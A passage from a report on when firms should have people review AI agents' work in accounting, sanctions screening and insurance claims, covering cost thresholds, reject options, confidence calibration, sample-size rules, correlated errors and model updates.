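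| $81 trillion entry | Credit far too large | None | Yes, within hours | 90 minutes after posting | No | Nobody | Two people missed it; account balances exposed it |

Most of the checks that failed relied on the same information, or the same mistaken belief, as the work they were checking. Three people at Citibank misread the same screen, and staff in Michigan followed the same logic trees as the software. The checks that worked used a separate source of information, such as a second watchlist, the bank's own balances, or a judge who heard the claimant's side.

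The time to discovery depended more on whether someone who stood to lose could see what had happened than on the size of the error, which mattered little. Citibank was losing its own money and noticed within a day. At Starling, a sanctioned customer had no reason to complain. Michigan's claimants had good reason to, but many didn't know they had been accused until the state took their tax refunds. The table probably makes discovery look quicker than it usually is, because it can't include errors that nobody has found.

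The cases also differ in who bore the harm. Citibank bore the loss when the controls it had chosen failed, but in Michigan and at Cigna most of the harm fell on people outside the organisation that chose the controls. In such a case, an organisation that counted only its own losses would set its controls too loosely.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an agent's output is wrong with probability *p*, and an error that nobody catches costs *L*. A review costs *c* and catches a share *d* of the errors. Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the firm pays *c* and still loses *p*(1 − *d*)*L* on average. The review is worth its cost when

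*c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* > *c* / (*dL*)

Suppose a review costs £5 and catches 80% of errors. If a miscoded invoice costs the firm £50, the review is worth its cost when the chance of an error is above 12.5%. If a missed sanctions match costs £500,000, the loss is 10,000 times larger, so the threshold falls by the same factor, to 0.00125%, or one in 80,000. These figures are invented, and in practice the two reviews would not cost the same.

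The threshold also depends on the cost of a review. At £30 an hour, £5 pays for ten minutes of an employee's time, which is a long time to spend on one invoice. *MADP* (2026) describes a deployment in which people took about 45 seconds to review each invoice that the system flagged, compared with about 120 seconds to process one by hand. A 45-second review would cost about 38p, which would lower the coding threshold from 12.5% to 0.9%. A firm whose review screen makes reviews this quick can therefore afford to check far more of its agent's work.

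A low catch rate raises the threshold because a poor review is worth less. If reviewers caught only 31% of errors, as people did with the hardest kind in the emissions experiment, the coding threshold would rise to 32%. When the loss is large, though, the firm should try to improve the review before it considers dropping it.

Reviewers also introduce errors into some correct work. If they wrongly changed 1% of correct codes, and each mistake cost £50, the coding threshold would rise to about 13.6%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends measuring how often reviewers introduce errors, along with the errors they accept, the time they take and the cases they leave unresolved.

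The formula treats each case separately, so it undervalues reviews that expose a shared fault. If a faulty template is about to miscode 400 invoices, a reviewer who catches the first can save the firm nearly £20,000 on the other 399. A firm should therefore check a random sample even when checking every invoice would waste money.

### Chow's rule and selective prediction

To apply the threshold, the firm needs to estimate *p* for each case. The study of when a classifier should decline to answer goes back to C. K. Chow in 1957, according to *Classification with Reject Option* (2025). Under Chow's rule, the classifier declines when the probability that its best answer is correct falls below a threshold set by the penalties for declining and for being wrong. For example, if the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the classifier answers only when it is more than 80%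 sure (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020).

The formula above is Chow's rule, adjusted for reviewers who miss errors. With the same invented figures, an agent would need 87.5% confidence to assign an invoice code and 99.99875% confidence to clear a sanctions alert.

Researchers now study this as selective prediction, in which a model answers some cases and abstains on others. In a related approach, learning to defer, the system also accounts for who will review the case. It might keep a hard case if the available reviewer would probably do worse.

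*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of case where a model may need to abstain, ambiguous and novel. In an ambiguous case, the available information doesn't settle the answer. An invoice that just says "chairs" may not show whether they are furniture or hired seating for an event, and training on more invoices won't supply the missing fact. A novel case, such as an invoice in an unfamiliar layout, is unlike anything in the training data. The agent may be confidently wrong about a novel case, so the firm should have ordinary code escalate the first few invoices from any new supplier, whatever the agent's confidence.

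### Why confidence scores need calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right, so that 90% of the outputs with a score of 90% are correct. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, proved that consistently overstating or understating confidence raises the expected cost. If the agent overstates its confidence by ten points, an invoice that scores 87.5% has a 22.5% chance of being wrong. Reviewing it would cost £5 and save £9 on average, but the agent passes it without review.

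A useful confidence score has to rank correct answers above wrong ones as well as be calibrated. An agent that is right 81% of the time could give every answer a score of 81%. Those scores would be perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer couldn't use them to decide which answers to check.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found almost this problem in a small language model that answered questions about short passages. The model's stated confidence was among the best calibrated of the scores they compared, but it took only eight different values across 10,705 answers. A cut-off of 50% would have let through nearly every answer, and 18% of those were wrong. A score they trained on the model's internal state was less well calibrated but ranked the answers much better. With the same cut-off, only 5% of the answers let through would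 have been wrong, although about a quarter of all correct answers would have gone to a person. A firm can fix poor calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, but this does not change the ranking.

*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), by Jin, Wang and colleagues at the Singaporean bank OCBC, found the same weakness with invoices. It tested two models on extracting details such as amounts and dates from business documents, and the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their mistakes. Asking the same model five times was no better, because it often gave the same wrong answer each time.

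They then built a separate score from evidence other than the model's own confidence. It checks whether the text is legible, whether the value appears in the same place as in similar documents, whether the amounts add up and whether a second model extracts the same value. On real invoices, they could use this score to approve 49% of the extracted details while keeping errors among them to 10% or less. With the models' own confidence, they could approve under 2%. When the error limit was 5%, the new score's share fell to 28%. Few accounting departments would accept even 5% of wrong amounts without another check, such as the three-way match.

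Agents that carry out long tasks may be worse at judging themselves. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a GPT-based agent assessing finished programming work estimated a 73% chance of success on average, when the true rate was 35%. A Gemini-based agent estimated 77%, when the true rate was 22%. Telling the agents to look for faults helped, but they were still confident in 45% of the work that failed.

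Training can reduce the bias. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training cut an agent's average calibration error on simulated household tasks from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent learned to recognise tasks it would fail, but was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A finance department needs an agent that can tell such attempts apart, because the agents in the APEX test often got the same task right on one run and wrong on another.

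### Keep the threshold outside the agent

If a firm tells its agent to escalate when unsure, when the agent escalates will depend heavily on the model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals, told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and let them act or escalate. GPT-5-mini acted in most cases once the stated accuracy passed about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, did so only above about 91%.

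DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also told models that an error cost four times as much as an escalation. Without extended reasoning, this only raised how often one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, made the lower-cost choice from 62% to 64%. With extended reasoning, the figure rose to 79%. After further training, the model chose correctly almost every time when the researchers supplied the accuracy figure. When they didn't, it made up a figure and chose correctly about 84% of the time.

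These are small or older models, and newer ones may follow cost instructions better. But a firm can avoid the problem by having the agent supply evidence and ordinary code apply the threshold. FRC guidance similarly suggests fixed rules for which tools an audit agent may use and when it needs authorisation. It also says a human checkpoint can come after a set amount of time or activity, which helps when an agent has worked for hours without identifying any reason to stop.

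*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule, which applies one threshold to every category, does not give the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different categories. An accounting department could set one for each account, since its agent may be reliable about rent but overconfident about repairs.

These scores can't provide the confidence that sanctions screening requires. An error target of 1% would be strict for document extraction, but it is 800 times the 0.00125% threshold. A bank can use the scores to decide which alerts an investigator sees first, but it needs stronger grounds to clear an alert without human review, such as a valid conflict between dates of birth.

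### What a clean test can establish

Before a firm lets an agent act alone, it needs evidence that the error rate is below the threshold. Suppose it tests *n* independent cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the upper 95% limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

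Meeting the 12.5% invoice threshold takes about 24 cases with no errors, which a clerk could check in a morning. (The rule is an approximation for more than 30 cases, and the exact number here is 23.) Meeting the sanctions threshold takes about 240,000 cases with no errors. At £5 each, those reviews would cost £1.2 million, and a single error would raise the upper limit on the error rate to about 0.002%, above the threshold.

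After 24 clean invoices, the error rate could be as high as 12.5%, but this upper limit is cautious and the true rate is probably much lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using such limits in cost calculations can be counterproductive, and recommends using everything already known about the rate. A firm with years of records from a similar tool could reasonably check fewer new cases, provided the records cover the same kind of work.

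Planting known cases can make the sanctions test far smaller. Suppose one alert in 1,000 is a true match. To keep misses below one in 80,000 alerts, the agent can miss at most 1.25% of the true matches. A bank could show this by testing the agent on about 240 planted customers with no misses, instead of on 240,000 ordinary alerts. None of the three models Huyut tested would meet this standard, since they missed 1.6% to 2.2%. The smaller test works only if the bank has a good estimate of how common true matches are and the planted names are as difficult as real ones.

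The firm also has to choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it on another. In *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026), the lowest threshold that reached 99% accuracy on one set of pages gave 98.7% on another. A stricter threshold, set with a statistical margin for this drop, reached 99.2% but let through 55% of the pages instead of 70%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* adds that a firm must not relax its threshold after seeing the errors in the final test. If no threshold meets the firm's limits, the system isn't ready to work alone.

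### Correlated errors and new versions

The rule of three assumes independent cases. If a firm tests 240 invoices, 20 from each of 12 suppliers, and finds no errors, the rule gives an upper limit of 1.25% on the error rate. But if the agent reads either all of a supplier's invoices correctly or none of them, the firm has effectively tested only 12 cases, and the limit is about 22%. Testing one invoice from each of 240 suppliers would give much stronger evidence for the same work.

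Using several copies of an agent adds little independent evidence. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that, in simulated prediction markets, ten agents built on the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

Different models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models tended to agree more on their errors, so a more accurate second model may not be a more independent one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies.

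A second model can still help, as it did with the real invoices that Jin and colleagues tested. But the firm should measure what share of the first model's actual errors the second model catches, because a reviewer model that catches 80% of errors in general may catch far fewer of those.

Updating an agent's model makes earlier test results less reliable, even if the new version is better on average. Suppose an agent codes 10,000 invoices a month, and an update fixes 150 errors the old version would have made but introduces 100 new ones. The agent makes 50 fewer errors overall, but the 100 new ones may be in accounts that the firm stopped checking because the old version handled them well. Researchers call these new errors "negative flips" (*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, 2026).

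Updating a model can flip many of its judgements from right to wrong. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether documents are relevant to a search. Of the judgements that Qwen 2.5 got right, Qwen 3.0 got 22.6% wrong. For the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, the figure was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. Because the result can vary with the prompt, a firm can't rely on someone else's test of the same update.

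Suppliers can also change a hosted model without changing its name, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out. A firm should ask for a fixed version and notice of any change. When an update arrives, the firm can run both versions on the same few thousand past cases and have people review the cases where the answers differ. This takes much less work than a full new test, but it won't find errors that both versions make.

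### Settings for four tasks

The table applies the method to four tasks. Its limits are examples that a firm would replace with its own figures.

| | Coding an invoice | Posting a closing entry | Clearing a sanctions alert | Refusing a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent may do alone | Choose the account | Post recurring entries that code can recalculate | Clear an alert if code finds a valid date conflict | Pay in full or request documents |
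| Needs a person first | Changes to supplier records | Estimates, corrections and locking the month | Clearing on the name alone | Every refusal or reduction |
| Value limit | £31,000 per invoice | £1,000 per entry and £10,000 a month | No payments while an alert is open | Nothing for refusals; £500 for payments |
| Escalation triggers | New supplier; confidence too low for the invoice's value | Missing or conflicting documents; an entry equal to an unexplained difference | Missing or placeholder date; possible spelling variant; decision that contradicts the findings | Any claim the agent would not pay in full |
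| Sampling | 50 random invoices a month | Ten recurring entries a month | Planted customers every month; extra checks on name-only clearances | Random refusals, including those without an appeal |
| Stop condition | Two sampled errors with one cause | Any entry posted without support | One planted customer cleared; an implausible fall in alerts | Two wrong refusals with one cause |
| Grounds for loosening | A year of samples shows a lower error rate | A year of clean closes for that type of entry | 240 planted customers without a miss | None for refusals; the payment limit may rise |
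| Grounds for tightening | More errors or a new model version | New accounting system or model version | New list format, customer group or model version | Reviewers approve planted wrong refusals |

Rearranging the formula gives the invoice limit, because a review pays when *L* is above *c* / (*dp*). If the agent miscodes 2% of invoices, a £5 review that catches 80% of errors pays when an error costs more than £312.50. If a miscoding costs about 1% of the invoice, or roughly £50 for the chairs, the agent can code invoices up to about £31,000 without review. That limit would double if the error rate fell to 1% and halve if it rose to 4%. The confidence threshold also rises with the amount, from 87.5% for the chairs to 98% near the limit.

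A monthly sample of 50 invoices has a 92% chance of including at least one affected by a fault that occurs in one invoice in 20. The sample is too small to measure a 2% error rate, because it would contain only one error on average. The firm should therefore use a year's samples to adjust the value limit, but act at once on a fault shared by several invoices.

Closing entries need a person more often because agents still do them badly. The best model that Benchek and colleagues tested met 51% of the criteria on accruals and schedules, compared with 59% on reconciliations, and fewer than one in ten of its runs were fully correct. The tasks were deliberately hard, but if an entry has a 90% chance of being wrong, a £50 review is worth paying for whenever an error would cost more than about £70. An agent can safely post the chairs' £80 monthly depreciation, since code can recalculate it, but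 a person should still review all the balances before the month closes.

For sanctions alerts, the code that compares dates should not also clear an alert just because two names have a low similarity score. When Huyut widened the name search, the policy rule did this and cleared nearly all of the extra listed people the wider search found. If the agent fails a monthly test with planted customers, the bank should recheck everyone the agent has cleared since it last passed.

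If two wrongly refused claims in the sample have the same cause, the insurer should search its past refusals for others with that cause and reopen them without waiting for appeals.

### Putting a price on harm to people

The formula needs a figure for *L*, but some losses have no agreed price. An insurer can estimate the cost of paying a false claim for spoiled food, but it can't calculate the harm to a patient who goes a month without rehabilitation, or to someone falsely accused of fraud just after losing a job, in the same way.

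The formula can at least show the monetary value of harm that a decision assumes. Suppose an insurer wants to stop reviewing its agent's refusals, of which 5% are wrong. A review costs £100 and catches 80% of the wrong ones, so catching one wrong refusal costs £2,500 on average. Dropping the reviews makes sense only if a wrong refusal does less than £2,500 of harm. If a wrong refusal denies a claimant a month of rehabilitation, a manager may be quite sure that the loss exceeds £2,500 without being able to put an exact figure on it.

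This doesn't answer the whole objection, because an average can hide who is harmed. A 2% error rate may be unacceptable if most of the errors affect people whose names follow one style of spelling. Firms therefore need to measure error rates separately for the groups most at risk. Where customers or claimants bear the loss, a firm should use the formula to justify extra reviews but not to remove existing ones.

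### Checkpoints that people are owed

Some checkpoints are needed however accurate the agent is. A person accused of benefit fraud should be able to answer the accusation before the state takes any money, even if the software is right 99.9% of the time. Some American laws require a clinician to decide medical refusals, and European law will require meaningful human intervention in certain decisions about bank customers. A firm can't remove these checkpoints just because they cost more than they save.

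The formula can conflict with the law, as sanctions screening shows. Suppose only one alert in 100,000 is a true match. Reviewing 100,000 alerts at £5 each would cost £500,000 and, with an 80% catch rate, would prevent an expected loss of £400,000. Under the formula, the bank would skip the reviews even if its agent cleared every alert without checking it. But a bank has a legal duty not to deal with sanctioned people, and budgeting for the fine doesn't remove that duty. A firm should therefore set the legally required checkpoints first and use the formula only for the remaining choices.

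Reviewers at a required checkpoint can still miss errors, so the firm should measure the catch rate there too.

### When escalations wear reviewers down

The formula also treats the catch rate as fixed, but the rate probably falls as the queue grows. Suppose a reviewer gets the 100 riskiest cases each day, five of which are wrong, and catches 80% of the errors, or four. The firm then lowers its threshold and sends 300 cases a day, seven of which are wrong. If fatigue cuts the catch rate to 40%, the reviewer now catches only about three errors a day.

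These numbers are invented, and the point at which extra cases start to do harm will differ between tasks and reviewers. A firm can find its own limit by planting errors in the cases it sends for review. Legally required reviews would take up reviewers' time first. Code would rank the other cases by *pdL*, the expected loss that a review could prevent, and assign them from the top until reviewers have as many as they can handle well.

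Better evidence can also shorten the queue without raising the risk. A bank's code can settle more alerts if the bank fills in missing dates of birth, and an accounting agent will see fewer ambiguous invoices if the department requires order numbers on them.
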